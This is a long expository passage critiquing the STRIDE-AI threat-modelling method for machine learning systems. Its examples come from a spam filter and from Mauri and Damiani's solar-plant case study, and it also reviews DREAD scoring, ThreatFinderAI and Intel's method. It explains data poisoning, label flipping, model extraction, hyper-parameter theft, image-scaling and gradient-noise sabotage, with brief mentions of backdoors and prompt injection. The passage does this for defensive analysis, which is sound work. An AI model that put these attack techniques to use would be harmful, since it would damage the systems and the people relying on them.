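An attacker can also raise the cost of training. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, describes adding examples on which the model has low confidence, so that it needs extra passes through the data to reach the desired accuracy. The company then pays for a lot of unnecessary computing. But if the finished filter works well, it would still count as available in STRIDE-AI, because the definition of availability doesn't include cost or time.

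Mauri and Damiani list denial of service as a threat to validation data and augmented data, but not to labelled data. This is inconsistent, because an attack on any of the three does its damage through the trained model, which has its own entry for denial of service. They should either count indirect damage and add an entry for labelled data, or record only what happens to the asset itself and remove the entries for validation and augmented data.

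### Validation data and held-out test cases

Companies use validation data for early stopping and to choose between finished candidate models. *Moshi Moshi?* (2025) presents an attack that manipulates this choice by tampering only with the validation data.

Suppose the email company has trained two filters. The small one makes 30 errors on 1,000 validation messages and takes 2 milliseconds per message. The large one makes 32 errors and takes 40 milliseconds. The company would choose the small filter, but an intruder replaces three validation messages with ones that the small filter gets wrong and the large one gets right. If both filters had classified the original three correctly, the small filter now has 33 errors and the large one still has 32. The company therefore deploys the large filter, which takes twenty times as long and is slightly less accurate on the original messages. *Moshi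 Moshi?* warns about this kind of result, in which a more expensive model burdens both the provider and the users.

Tampering clearly describes how the attack works. The result is denial of service in the ordinary sense, because the service may become slow. But the large filter's verdicts are still useful, so availability is unaffected under STRIDE-AI's definition. A team would need to add speed and cost to that definition before relying on it here.

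Held-out test cases, such as the password-reset emails, fail if the accuracy measured on them doesn't match what the business needs. The listed threats are tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. The example is the "slicing attack", which adds chosen groups of data to distort the measured accuracy. Mauri and Damiani's citation for this attack is a general handbook on building machine learning applications, which is weak support for an attack on a real system.

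Suppose the company has 200 test cases, 50 of them password resets, and the filter wrongly blocks 20 of those resets but makes no other errors. Its accuracy is 90%, low enough for somebody to investigate. An intruder then adds 800 easy messages of other kinds, which the filter classifies correctly. With 20 errors in 1,000 cases, accuracy rises to 98% and nobody investigates. Mauri and Damiani point out the weakness, which is that the evaluation reduces everything to a single number. If the company reported password resets separately, it would see 60% accuracy on them both before and after the attack.

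An attacker can also make a good model look bad. Mauri and Damiani mention that carelessly chosen test cases can trigger unneeded retraining. This would help an attacker who had already filed false spam reports, because the model could then learn from them.

They don't explain why held-out cases need confidentiality. Presumably, someone who knew the cases could build a model that passes them but fails on others. The same reasoning applies to validation data, which have no entry for disclosure. A supplier competing to sell the company a filter would benefit from seeing either set.

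### The feature pipeline

STRIDE-AI covers the feature pipeline with two assets, the pre-processing algorithms and the pre-processed data. It lists tampering and denial of service threats for both.

The main example is the image-scaling attack, which exploits the way many systems shrink pictures to a standard size before analysing them. Suppose the spam filter reduces attached pictures from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 100 by 100 by keeping one pixel from each 10-by-10 block. A spammer who knows which pixels it keeps can use them to draw a cat and leave the other 99% of the picture as an advertisement for watches. The filter then analyses only the cat, while the recipient sees the advertisement with faint speckling.

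The company can fix this by averaging all 100 pixels in each block. The one pixel the spammer altered then shifts the average by at most 1% of the range from black to white. To hide a cat again, the spammer would have to change much more of the picture, and people would notice.

Here it helps to list the algorithm as a separate asset. An analyst who wrote only "tampering: pre-processed data" might try to restrict who can edit the folder of shrunken pictures. That wouldn't stop the attack, because the company's own program produces the misleading picture from an attachment that anyone can send.

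Mauri and Damiani also describe a schema-based denial of service. If the pre-processing program uses a schema to find the sender's address in each message, an attacker can delete that part of the schema so that the program can no longer find the address. This is denial of service in the usual sense, since the filter may stop working altogether.

They also say that confidentiality requires pre-processing not to harvest information about the data, but they list no threat of disclosure. This omission could matter. If the email company cleans its messages with an outside firm's software, it should check whether the software keeps copies.

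An attacker can distort feature selection by poisoning the training data, and checking the pipeline's code for changes would not reveal this. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) compares the features a learning algorithm selects from clean and poisoned data. The poisoned model gives more weight to less relevant features, although the attack was not specifically designed to have that effect. For example, a poisoned spam filter might give more weight to a message's length than to the link inside it.

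### Hyper-parameters

STRIDE-AI assigns information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege to hyper-parameters. They are worth stealing because good settings improve a model's predictions and take trial and error to find. Mauri and Damiani mention theft of the setting that balances fitting the training data closely against keeping the model simple.

A tiny example shows how such a theft could work. Suppose a model predicts *y* as *w* times *x*, and a training service chooses the weight *w* that minimizes

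(y − wx)² + λw².

The first term measures the error, the second penalizes large weights, and λ is the secret setting. At the minimum, the slope of this expression with respect to *w* is zero. Rearranging gives

λ = x(y − wx) / w.

A customer who supplied the training example x = 2, y = 10 and got back the weight w = 4 can calculate that λ = 2 × (10 − 8) / 4 = 1. Real models have many more weights and examples, which makes λ easier to steal because each weight adds another equation for it.

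STRIDE-AI does not list tampering as a threat to hyper-parameters, and the omission is hard to defend. Mauri and Damiani write that hyper-parameters should not change during training, and they call altering them to over-fit the model "tampering". The security company Sophos lists hyper-parameter tampering under tampering in its STRIDE table for AI systems.

An attacker can also influence these settings through the data, because companies choose them by testing what works. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* examines how a trusted validation set affects this attack. On two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, a larger validation set led to more damage when the model had no penalty on large weights. The attacker designs the poison to cause errors on the validation data, and having more examples makes the poison work better on new data too. When the model had a penalty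 and the learner chose its strength, the best validation set size could depend on the task.

### Model parameters and trained models

STRIDE-AI assigns model parameters the same three threats as hyper-parameters, with model extraction as the example. Suppose the spam filter has 500 features and scores a message by adding a constant to the weights of the features present. If it shows users the score, an outsider can copy the filter with 501 queries. A blank message reveals the constant, and 500 more messages, each with a single feature, reveal the weights.

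Siva Kumar and colleagues report that researchers recovered a credit-risk model from the commercial service BigML in ten minutes, using 1,150 queries. Returning only predicted labels, without confidence scores, would force an attacker to send more queries. But *Prediction Poisoning*, by Schiele, Fritz and Orekondy, reports that limiting the information in predictions doesn't by itself work against the theft of deep neural networks. The paper proposes altering the predictions so that a copy trained on them performs worse.

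In the case study of their 2021 paper, Mauri and Damiani treated parameters and hyper-parameters as one asset and assigned it two security properties, integrity and non-repudiation. In 2022 they assigned confidentiality, availability and authorization to each of them. The two lists do not overlap, and they do not explain the difference.

STRIDE-AI should have kept integrity as a property to protect during training, because *(A)iSpy* (2026) demonstrates an attack that damages the weights at that stage. The attack adds random noise to the gradients, the corrections that the learning algorithm makes to the weights. The noise is a hundred to a thousand times weaker than typical corrections early in training, and it begins only near the end, after the last planned reduction in the size of the corrections.

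Across nine combinations of model and dataset, this consistently lowered the accuracy of the finished model. Accuracy fell gradually over the last 13% to 47% of training, and without a clean run for comparison, the developers could not have distinguished the decline from ordinary variation between runs. The attacker did not change the data, the labels, the model's architecture or the optimizer (the procedure that applies the corrections).

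An analyst who protected only the data assets would have no defence against this. One who looked up model parameters would find denial of service listed as the threat, and might blame the poor accuracy on unsuitable settings. The analyst would ask whether someone had interfered only if tampering were listed too.

Trained models do have that entry, along with denial of service. They ordinarily fail because live data differ too much from the training data. An attacker can also deliberately cause a failure by replacing the model file with a poisoned one, which Mauri and Damiani consider more likely when the model is in the cloud. They cite Schiele and colleagues for this, but that work is about a defence against theft, which has little in common with this attack except the word "poisoning".

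The attack is a reasonable concern. *AI Integrity* calls it a model swap and recommends checksums as the most promising defence. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and any change to the weights will almost certainly change it. Developers can sign the copies they save during training, then verify at each later stage that they still have the same file. This protects the weights only after they are signed. If somebody has sabotaged the training run, as in *(A)iSpy*, the developers will sign the damaged weights and every later check will pass.

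The trained model row also omits a relevant threat, information disclosure. A trained model contains its parameters, so a thief who copies the file doesn't need to extract the model through queries. An analyst who lists the trained model and its parameters as separate assets will find tampering under the first and disclosure under the second, but one who lists only "the weights" could miss one of these threats, depending on which row they use.

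### Deployed models and their inferences

The deployed model is the asset outsiders can usually reach, and the only one to which STRIDE-AI assigns all six threats. It fails when it performs below the required level or when somebody has tampered with it to benefit a third party. Mauri and Damiani list example attacks on it, including evasion, model inversion and membership inference.

Siva Kumar and colleagues give details of several attacks of this kind and the property that each one violates:

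| Attack on a deployed model | What researchers did | Property violated |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation (evasion) | Added noise to an X-ray to change the verdict | Integrity |
| Model inversion | Reconstructed faces well enough for people to pick them from a line-up with 95% accuracy | Confidentiality |
| Membership inference | Predicted a patient's main medical procedure from attributes such as age and hospital | Confidentiality |
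| Reprogramming | Made an image classifier count squares | Integrity and availability |

They use only three properties, so this table could not have contained spoofing, repudiation or elevation of privilege. Mauri and Damiani use all six but don't give a clear example of those three threats either, though examples are easy to think of. In spoofing, a criminal could set up a server that poses as the company's filter and returns false verdicts. In repudiation, the company could deny that its filter ever blocked a customer's invoice. In elevation of privilege, somebody could use the filter without an account. Sophos gives a real case of elevation of privilege from March 2023, when a misconfigured cache exposed private data from ChatGPT and an attacker could retrieve them with a follow-up request. All of these are familiar problems of web services, and conventional STRIDE covers them well.

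The attacks in the table are different because they need no special access. Siva Kumar and colleagues stress that the attacker sends queries just as a legitimate user would. Passwords and permissions, the natural defenses against elevation of privilege, therefore do little to stop these attacks unless the company can refuse suspicious customers. The deployed model row correctly marks all six threats as possible, but it doesn't show this difference or which threats need attention first.

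STRIDE-AI assigns spoofing, tampering, denial of service and elevation of privilege to inferences. According to Mauri and Damiani, inferences fail when they have high entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and so convey little useful information. If a filter gives a message a 50% chance of being spam, the entropy is one bit, the maximum for two categories. At 99%, it is 0.08 bits.

This is a useful warning sign, but it misses some important failures. If an attacker changes a verdict from "99% spam" to "99% legitimate", the entropy stays the same. A useless filter that labels every message legitimate with complete confidence has an entropy of zero.

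The example attack on inferences is eavesdropping, but information disclosure is not listed as a threat to them. This follows from the definitions. Under STRIDE-AI's definition of confidentiality, an inference may expose the model's input and output, so an eavesdropper who sees only the output does not violate it. However, receiving that output without permission violates authorization, which maps to elevation of privilege.

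Few security engineers would look for eavesdropping under elevation of privilege, because the usual response to elevation of privilege is to check people's permissions, while the response to eavesdropping is to encrypt the connection. For this threat, Mauri and Damiani cite *Distributed Inference in the Presence of Eavesdroppers* (2015), which comes from research on sensor networks that jointly detect something, a field that treats eavesdropping as a secrecy problem. Their own course slides on STRIDE-AI describe theft of inference data, as well as theft of training data by eavesdropping, for which they recommend encryption. A stolen prediction may not matter much for a spam filter, but it is the most sensitive data in a system that predicts whether a patient has cancer.

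### Starting points for an expert

The most charitable interpretation of these gaps is that each row is only a starting point. Mauri and Damiani write that the expert "chooses a set of properties of interest" for each asset, and that teams should keep updating their failure modes as they learn more. Their own case study of solar power plants departs from the rows. They give raw data the integrity property missing from its row in the general table, and give one stream of inferences non-repudiation.

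At other times they use the rows as finished answers. In the same case study, they reason that the training data need integrity and authenticity because they are labelled data. They don't add confidentiality to either of the two inference assets. They also left the general rows for raw data, labelled data and inferences unchanged between the 2021 and 2022 papers.

A starting point should also suit its users. Mauri and Damiani wrote STRIDE-AI for security practitioners who have to deal with machine learning, and they are the people least likely to notice a missing entry. A missing entry may mean that nobody ever discusses the threat, whereas practitioners can cross out an unnecessary one in a few minutes.

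Microsoft's older chart offers an easy remedy because it assigns tampering, information disclosure and denial of service to every data store. If an analyst treats the eight data assets as data stores, the chart gives 24 entries, of which 15 are already in STRIDE-AI. The other nine include tampering with raw data, denial of service through labelled data and disclosure of inferences. Treating the parameters and hyper-parameters as stored files restores tampering for both. STRIDE-AI also has five data entries that are not in the chart, all under spoofing and elevation of privilege. Using both gives the analyst 29 questions about data instead of 20, and the analyst can still use STRIDE-AI's failure modes to make each question specific.

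## A worked case: failure prediction for solar power plants

Mauri and Damiani have published one case study of STRIDE-AI, which applies the method to a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. Lightsource, a large European renewable energy company, wants to repair parts before they break and cause power cuts. The model runs on TOREADOR, a data analysis platform that the European Union funded for companies with little expertise. The project ran from 2016 to 2018 on a budget of €6.3 million, according to the University of Salento.

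Damiani led the ten-member consortium that built TOREADOR, according to *Big data analytics for dummies*, an article on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal. He was therefore assessing his own project's platform. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* states that the consortium had put the solar pilot on the platform by the end of 2018. The threat analysis came out in 2021, so it describes an existing system, not a design.

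### From the sensors to the dashboard

The data take this route:

1. Sensors at a power station send measurements to a data logger, a networked card at the site.
2. The logger signs the readings and forwards them to a receiver on Lightsource's own computers.
3. An anonymity agent collects the data and pre-processes them. It removes the metadata from live data but not from training data, which carry only dummy metadata.
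4. The agent's output goes to a connector on the TOREADOR platform.
5. TOREADOR stores the data, then uses them to train and validate the model or to predict failures.
6. Once the model is in service, its predictions go back to Lightsource.
7. Lightsource employees log into a dashboard and examine the predictions.
8. The company acts on them, for example by servicing a part that the model expects to fail.

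The signature in the second step is a number that the logger calculates from the readings with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the readings were signed by a holder of the secret key and have not changed since. The logger has a "root of trust", a protected component that the rest of the system relies on for guarantees like these.

To keep the case simple, Mauri and Damiani consider only one kind of monitoring device, the G59 relay, which protects the connection between a plant and the grid. It reports energy, power, voltage, current, frequency and alarms. The metadata describe the plant, including its GPS coordinates, dates of operation and owner.

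### Two threats to the training data

They examine the training data stream more closely than any other asset. It carries labelled records from Lightsource to TOREADOR. They classify it as labelled data, so the threats listed for it in their general table are spoofing and tampering.

The analyst then asks the system's developers what would have to be true for each threat to occur, and draws the answers as a threat tree, with the threat at the top and the conditions underneath. Two conditions are joined by "and" if both must hold, or by "or" if either is enough.

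An attacker can spoof either platform, posing as TOREADOR to Lightsource or as Lightsource to TOREADOR. This is possible if the connection between the two platforms is unauthenticated or if the attacker has stolen credentials for one of them. Mauri and Damiani call this a standard failure of distributed systems. They add that TOREADOR supports two-factor authentication, but that if Lightsource's users have only a username and password, an attacker may find it easier to crack the password or obtain it through a phishing email. In Mauri and Damiani's course slides, the tree with these conditions has "tampering" at the top, although the conditions match the papers' account of spoofing.

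The tampering tree has more to do with machine learning. It covers these actions:

| Action | What the attacker does | Does the logger's signature expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Adds records that did not come from Lightsource | Yes |
| Modification of readings | Changes the measurements, at random or with an algorithm | Yes |
| Label flipping | Changes the labels on genuine measurements | No |

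The last column contains the best result of the case study. The loggers sign the data points, so the analyst can delete the injection branch. The slides call this "tree pruning", which is a good way to show what a control achieves. But Lightsource adds the labels after the loggers sign, so the signatures don't prevent label flipping, and the analyst has to keep the label-flipping branch.

### Signed readings with unsigned labels

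Suppose Lightsource has 1,000 training records, and 40 of them show a particular dip in voltage. In all 40 cases a part failed within a month, so the label is "failure". An attacker changes 30 of these labels to "no failure". In the altered data, the dip precedes a failure only 10 times out of 40, so the model estimates the risk at 25%. If the dashboard displays a warning only above 50%, employees won't see one the next time the voltage dips this way. All 1,000 signatures are still valid, because the attacker did not change any measurements.

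An analyst who had written "training data: signed" next to tampering would have missed this. The threat tree helps because it splits tampering into separate actions, and the analyst checks the control against each one. Knowing where in the pipeline the labels come from also helps, and a list of assets alone doesn't show that.

Moving the signature would be hard because the logger records a voltage dip before anyone knows whether the part will fail next month, so there is no label to sign yet. Lightsource could instead require whoever assigns a label to sign it together with the reading. TOREADOR would then reject any pair in which the label or the reading had changed. An attacker who controls the labelling program could still have false labels signed. The company could look for these by comparing a sample of the labels with its repair records.

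Mauri and Damiani suggest a distributed ledger as a general control, but they don't propose a specific fix for the labels. A distributed ledger is a shared record that no single participant can rewrite unnoticed. It would show if someone changed a label after Lightsource recorded it, but it would also preserve a label that was false from the start.

Deleting the injection branch is justified only if TOREADOR checks the signatures and they are still valid when the data arrive. The paper doesn't discuss these conditions. If the anonymity agent alters any data that a signature covers, the check fails. The agent leaves the metadata on training records, which helps, but it may do other pre-processing. It could check each logger's signature and then sign its own output, but then Lightsource would have to protect the agent's key as well.

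The logger's key also has to stay secret. The slides by Mauri and Damiani list a threat in which an attacker physically reaches the root of trust and steals the key, and they recommend surveillance of the site. They treat this as a way to steal data, but someone with the key could also sign fake readings, which would bring back the branch that the analyst had just deleted.

Valid signatures don't prove that the records are complete, either. If an attacker deletes all 40 records with the voltage dip, the remaining 960 pass every check and the model never learns the warning sign. Lightsource could detect the deletion by having the loggers number the records before signing them. Signatures also can't detect problems that start before the logger, such as interference with a sensor, because the logger signs whatever it receives.

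An attacker could also combine the two directions of spoofing to make label flipping easier. By posing as TOREADOR, the attacker receives genuine signed readings from Lightsource. By also posing as Lightsource, the attacker can pass them on to the real TOREADOR with false labels, and every signature is still valid. Mauri and Damiani say that spoofing may lead to tampering, but they keep the two trees separate. A team using the method should connect them, because stronger authentication between the platforms would block this way of flipping labels even if the labels are unsigned.

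### Whether slowing a model down is tampering

The other asset in the worked example is the trained model. The general table lists tampering and denial of service as threats to it, but Mauri and Damiani draw a tree only for tampering, which they describe as interference with the model's remote execution. In their example, someone with access to the platform forces the model to run on an ordinary processor instead of its graphics processor, a chip that does many calculations at once. Predictions then take twice as long and are out of date when they arrive.

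The attack delays predictions, which degrades the service, and conventional STRIDE classifies that as denial of service. STRIDE-AI's definition of availability sets no time limit, but it requires useful outputs, and a warning that arrives after the part has failed is useless. The attack could also be called tampering, because the attacker changes a setting and STRIDE-AI's definition of integrity covers all information that the lifecycle uses. However, the model's weights are intact, and the same readings still produce the same prediction.

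Denial of service is the better heading because it would lead the analyst to other ways of delaying predictions. For instance, an attacker could flood the connector with data without changing how the model runs. The setting would then be one branch of the tree, with its own control, such as limiting who can change it.

The harm depends on the schedule. If a prediction takes two seconds, two more hardly matter for a part that will fail next week. But suppose Lightsource runs one large job each day that takes 14 hours. If the time doubled to 28 hours, each job would finish after the next one should have started, and the backlog would grow by four hours a day. After 30 days, the predictions would be five days further behind. Mauri and Damiani don't say how quickly Lightsource needs its predictions, so it's hard to judge how serious their example is.

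Putting the slowdown under tampering also leaves out the more obvious kind, in which somebody replaces the model file or edits the weights. This could be worse for Lightsource, because employees would probably notice late predictions, but a model that overlooked failures at a few chosen plants might seem to be working normally.

### Ranking the threats with DREAD

To decide which threats deserve attention first, Mauri and Damiani use DREAD, a scoring scheme that Microsoft developed to go with STRIDE and later abandoned. The name stands for five ratings, which their slides explain with these questions:

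- **Damage potential:** What are the consequences of a successful attack?
- **Reproducibility:** Does the attack work every time, or only in certain circumstances?
- **Exploitability:** How skilled must the attacker be?
- **Affected users:** How many users would a successful attack affect?
- **Discoverability:** How likely is an attacker to know that the vulnerability exists?

Each rating runs from 1 to 10, and a higher number means more risk, so an easy attack gets a high rating for exploitability. The final score is the average of the five:

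| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing of training data | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Tampering with training data | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 22 | 4.4 |
| Tampering with the model | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 26 | 5.2 |

They rate all three as medium risk but don't define the range that counts as medium. They give no score for the denial-of-service threat to the model, unless the slowdown they scored as tampering counts.

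They explain some of the ratings for the training data but none of those for the model. Spoofing could let an attacker plant a backdoor or substitute false figures for power production or consumption, which would distort the company's reports. They say that tampering by adding new records takes more effort than flipping labels, because the loggers sign the data points. This is hard to reconcile with the threat tree, where they had removed the injection branch altogether because of the signatures. The single score for tampering also covers both adding records, which the company has largely blocked, and flipping labels, which it hasn't. A separate score for label flipping would be more useful, since that is where Lightsource needs to act.

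The scores are also too close together to support a firm ranking. If each rating could be off by one point in either direction, so could each average. Spoofing would then lie between 3.0 and 5.0, tampering with data between 3.4 and 5.4, and tampering with the model between 4.2 and 6.2. These ranges allow any order of the three.

An error of one point is a modest assumption. In their slides, Mauri and Damiani rate a similar threat, in which somebody intercepts the connection and substitutes training data. They give it 3 for damage, but comment that the potential for damage is high because the attacker could plant a permanent backdoor. In the papers, spoofing can also produce a backdoor, and its damage rating is 5. In the slides, they define discoverability by what an attacker is likely to know, but justify a rating of 5 by commenting that the substitution is difficult to discover by testing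 the model. That comment concerns what the defender can detect, and it could support a lower rating instead.

Mauri and Damiani concede that DREAD's subjectivity can lead to inconsistent results. They note that DREAD is no longer recommended for use on its own, and use it here as a quick preliminary assessment. For evidence on subjectivity, they cite Shoufan and Damiani (2017), *On inter-Rater reliability of information security experts*. In that experiment, 20 security experts rated the need for confidentiality, integrity and availability in 45 scenarios where drones exchange control signals and information with the ground.

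Agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa between 13.8% and 20.1% depending on the scenario. Fleiss' kappa is 0% when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 100% when they always agree. For example, if experts used three ratings equally often, two of them would agree a third of the time by chance, and about 47% of the time at a kappa of 20%. Shoufan and Damiani also found that 14 of the 20 experts were biased towards a particular rating, and that recruiting more than ten experts did not make the results more reliable. Agreement was somewhat higher in scenarios where most experts thought tight security was necessary, and among the six experts without a bias.

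The experiment did not test DREAD, so it doesn't show how much the scores for Lightsource would vary. It may be more relevant to an earlier step of STRIDE-AI, in which an expert chooses the security properties that matter for each asset. The 20 experts did a similar task, and disagreement at this step changes which threats are listed. Shoufan and Damiani recommend giving experts some practice problems first and looking for a group whose members agree. Lightsource could do this easily, but agreement wouldn't guarantee that the group was right.

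STRIDE-AI contains one check on the scores. Mauri and Damiani suggest that the severity of a failure mode, which engineers estimate during FMEA, could set a minimum for the severity of the associated threat. This would stop a security analyst from giving a low score to something the engineers consider disastrous. The case study includes no severity scores for failure modes, so it does not use this check.

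### What the full mapping leaves out

An appendix to the 2022 paper lists the threats to eight assets in the Lightsource system:

| Asset | Threats |
|---|---|
| Excess raw data | Spoofing, tampering |
| Raw data (stream) | Spoofing, tampering |
| Raw data (batch) | Spoofing, tampering, elevation of privilege |
| Training data (stream) | Spoofing, tampering |
| Training and validation data (stream) | Spoofing, tampering, repudiation, elevation of privilege |
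| Input data (stream) | Spoofing, tampering, repudiation |
| Inferences (stream) | Spoofing, tampering, repudiation, denial of service |
| Inferences (batch) | Spoofing, tampering, denial of service, elevation of privilege |

In the general tables, denial of service applies to seven of the eight data assets and spoofing to only three, whereas here spoofing and tampering apply to all eight and denial of service to two. The change is partly reasonable, because these data travel between two organizations, and each needs to know who sent them and whether anyone has altered them. But Mauri and Damiani don't explain it, and it removes threats as well as adding ones that suit the system. Raw data gain integrity but lose the confidentiality and availability listed in their general row.

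None of the eight assets has an entry for information disclosure, which is surprising because the system has an agent that removes metadata to preserve anonymity. The predictions could be sensitive too, since they show which plants are about to have equipment trouble. The course slides on the same case include threats of data theft. The spoofing tree also implies disclosure, because an attacker posing as TOREADOR would receive whatever Lightsource sends.

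The 2022 appendix also lists no model assets, not even the trained model from the worked example, although Mauri and Damiani describe it as the complete mapping of all the assets they identified. The corresponding table in their 2021 paper had a ninth row, which the appendix drops, for the model's parameters and hyper-parameters. The threats in that row do not overlap with those in the parameters row of the 2022 general table. A team that followed the 2021 row would protect Lightsource's weights against alteration but not theft, while a team that followed the 2022 row would protect them against theft but not alteration.

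## Later asset-based methods: ThreatFinderAI and Intel's graded capabilities

Mauri and Damiani chose every entry in STRIDE-AI's tables by hand, and a team that uses the method has to repeat much of that work for its own system. Two later methods also start from a list of assets but change the later steps. ThreatFinderAI, a free web tool from the University of Zurich, looks up the threats to each asset automatically. A method from Intel replaces the yes-or-no entries with grades for how much of an asset an attacker can read or change.

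### ThreatFinderAI's seven steps

*Asset-driven Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) criticizes STRIDE-AI because its manual mapping scales badly and adapts poorly when a system changes. The paper's tool, ThreatFinderAI, takes its security properties from STRIDE-AI and ENISA but uses none of STRIDE's six threat categories, so users don't have to work out how a category such as spoofing applies to a dataset.

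The bachelor's thesis behind ThreatFinderAI, Sharif's *Design and Implementation of a Threat Modeling Approach for AI-based Systems* (2023), repeats the definitions of all six STRIDE-AI properties almost unchanged. The later tool offers only five to choose from, according to *ThreatFinderAI*, a short demonstration paper by Von der Assen, Huertas and colleagues. It leaves out authenticity, so an email company that worries most about a fake server posing as its spam filter can't select that as its main concern.

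Wäspi (2025), in *Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach*, lists the tool's seven steps. For the email company, they would go like this:

1. **Requirements.** The company describes the project and names one key asset and one key property, such as stored mail and confidentiality.
2. **Architecture.** It draws the system in a diagram editor or uploads an existing drawing.
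3. **Assets.** The tool reads the symbols in the drawing and lists the assets they stand for.
4. **Threats.** The tool looks up threats to those assets in published catalogues.
5. **Threat analysis.** The company reviews the list and keeps the threats that matter. The tool highlights those that affect the key asset or property.
6. **Controls.** The tool suggests countermeasures that fit each threat's stage in the lifecycle, and the company picks from them.
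7. **Risk.** The company estimates what the remaining threats could cost, and the tool runs a simulation.

The first five steps follow the ENISA process that STRIDE-AI also uses, except that the fifth doesn't check whether the system is vulnerable to known attacks. The company only decides which of the suggested threats are relevant and has to find out by other means whether any would succeed.

### From a drawing to a list of threats

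The tool recognizes assets by their stencils, which are ready-made diagram symbols with machine-readable labels. It has 72, one for each asset in ENISA's 2020 list. Users don't need to redraw an old diagram, because they can place stencils on top of it. For example, the stencil for "pre-processed data set" goes over the box that represents that data set.

The stencils cover more kinds of asset than STRIDE-AI's tables. Of the 72 stencils, 37 represent actors, processes and tools, the three groups that Mauri and Damiani left out. For example, an email company worried about careless labelling can include the labelling process in its diagram, next to the data engineers who run it.

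Sharif's original program finds the group an asset belongs to, such as data or models, and returns every threat that lists this group among its affected assets. The knowledge base that von der Assen and colleagues built from ENISA's report holds 96 threat descriptions. They later added two other sources: the AI Exchange, a guide to AI threats and controls from the software security foundation OWASP, and ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems from the research organization MITRE. The tool connects these to the diagram by asset group and lifecycle stage.

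Matching by group saves a lot of work, but it loses most of the detail that makes an asset list useful. Raw data and labelled data both belong to the data group, so Sharif's program returns the same threats for both. In STRIDE-AI, the two share only the spoofing threat. Mauri and Damiani's rows have gaps, but they do show that a label can go wrong in ways that an unlabelled message can't.

The result also depends on which assets somebody listed for each threat in the catalogue. Sharif prints the entry for data poisoning, which describes injecting incorrect data into training or validation sets. It lists processes, tools and models as the affected assets, but not data. If the email company drew only its datasets, the program wouldn't suggest poisoning. A complete diagram would include a model, so the threat would appear under the model, and the company might look for controls there instead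 of on the data that the attacker changes.

The same is true of the security properties. The code that Wäspi prints highlights a threat if its catalogue entry names the chosen property as a potential impact, without applying STRIDE-AI's definition of that property. Mauri and Damiani define availability as useful output, for example, but their definition affects the list only if the person who wrote the catalogue entry meant the same thing by availability.

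Wäspi also added an option that sends the diagram to a language model and asks it to identify threats. The tool then displays only the catalogue threats whose names contain one of the model's answers, so "prompt injection" brings up both direct and indirect prompt injection. The language model can therefore shorten the list but can't add threats that the catalogue lacks. The tool doesn't check whether an answer contains a threat's name, so the answer "data poisoning attack" would not bring up the entry "data poisoning".

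### Estimating losses

For the last step, users give a range for the number of incidents, a range for the loss from each one, and their confidence in the estimate. The tool treats each loss as log-normal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. Losses are therefore never negative, and a few are much larger than the rest. The tool treats the number of incidents as Poisson, the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady average rate.

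Von der Assen and colleagues give figures for a legal advisory company that was considering using a language model to draft letters. One risk was losing customers after a leak. The company expected, with 90% confidence, between zero and five such incidents in ten years, each costing 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs.

If 90% of losses lie in that range, the median loss is the geometric mean of its two ends:

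√(100,000 × 500,000) ≈ 224,000 francs.

The standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(500,000 / 100,000) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.49, where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations on each side of the centre that encloses 90% of a bell curve. The average loss is higher than the median, because the occasional very large loss pulls it up:

224,000 × e^(0.49² / 2) ≈ 252,000 francs.

In each run of the simulation, the tool draws the number of incidents and a loss for each, then adds up the losses. After 100,000 runs, it reports an optimistic, a middle and a pessimistic total. For this risk, they were about 1.2 million, 1.8 million and 2.7 million francs.

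These totals are hard to reconcile with the inputs. At 2.5 incidents per decade, the midpoint of the range, the average total would be about 630,000 francs. Even at five incidents, it would be 1.26 million, well short of the middle figure. Von der Assen and colleagues also describe the results as annualized, which would make the gap ten times wider. A company that uses the tool should do this multiplication before presenting the output to its board.

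The Poisson assumption is questionable here too. One leak could bring a fine, a lawsuit and the departure of several customers in the same month, and a company that has lost some customers this way may be more likely to lose others. Treating such events as independent makes very bad years look rarer than they are. Running the simulation more times doesn't improve the guesses that go into it, and von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of data on AI risks makes it impossible to prove the estimates correct.

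### Intel's eight asset types and nine capabilities

*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) departs further from STRIDE and keeps none of its categories. It starts from confidentiality, integrity and availability, which correspond to STRIDE's information disclosure, tampering and denial of service. Spoofing, repudiation and elevation of privilege have no counterpart. An analyst can still record impersonation as a way for an attacker to gain access, but the method has no place for a contractor who denies having supplied false labels, because the denial doesn't give the contractor access to anything.

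They divide the things worth protecting into eight types:

| Asset type | In the spam filter |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Incoming messages |
| Outputs | Verdicts |
| Output details or explanations | The probability that comes with a verdict |
| Datasets | Stored messages and their labels |
| Model parameters | The weights, and the corrections made to them in training |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | The rule for stopping training early |
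| Validation or monitoring results | Error counts on the validation messages |
| Hyper-parameters | The settings that govern training |

The datasets type covers what STRIDE-AI splits into raw, pre-processed, labelled, augmented and validation data. But incoming messages have their own type, unlike in STRIDE-AI's general tables. Output details are separate from outputs because some attacks need a confidence score and others need only a verdict. Validation results are on the list because attackers can use them. For example, a spammer who obtained a report on which advertisements the filter tends to miss would know what to send.

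For each asset, the analyst then asks which of nine capabilities an attacker could have:

| Property | Capability | What the attacker can do | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Inspect | Read the whole asset | A thief copies the weights |
| Confidentiality | Partially inspect | Read part of it | An employee reads one customer's reports |
| Confidentiality | Indirectly inspect | Infer something about it from its use or effects | A stranger works out a weight from the verdicts |
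| Confidentiality | Monitor | See whether and how often the system uses it | An outsider sees how often the company retrains |
| Integrity | Make arbitrary changes | Change any part, without constraints | An intruder rewrites the message archive |
| Integrity | Make limited changes | Change only part of it, or only in certain ways | A labeller changes a few labels that nobody will check |
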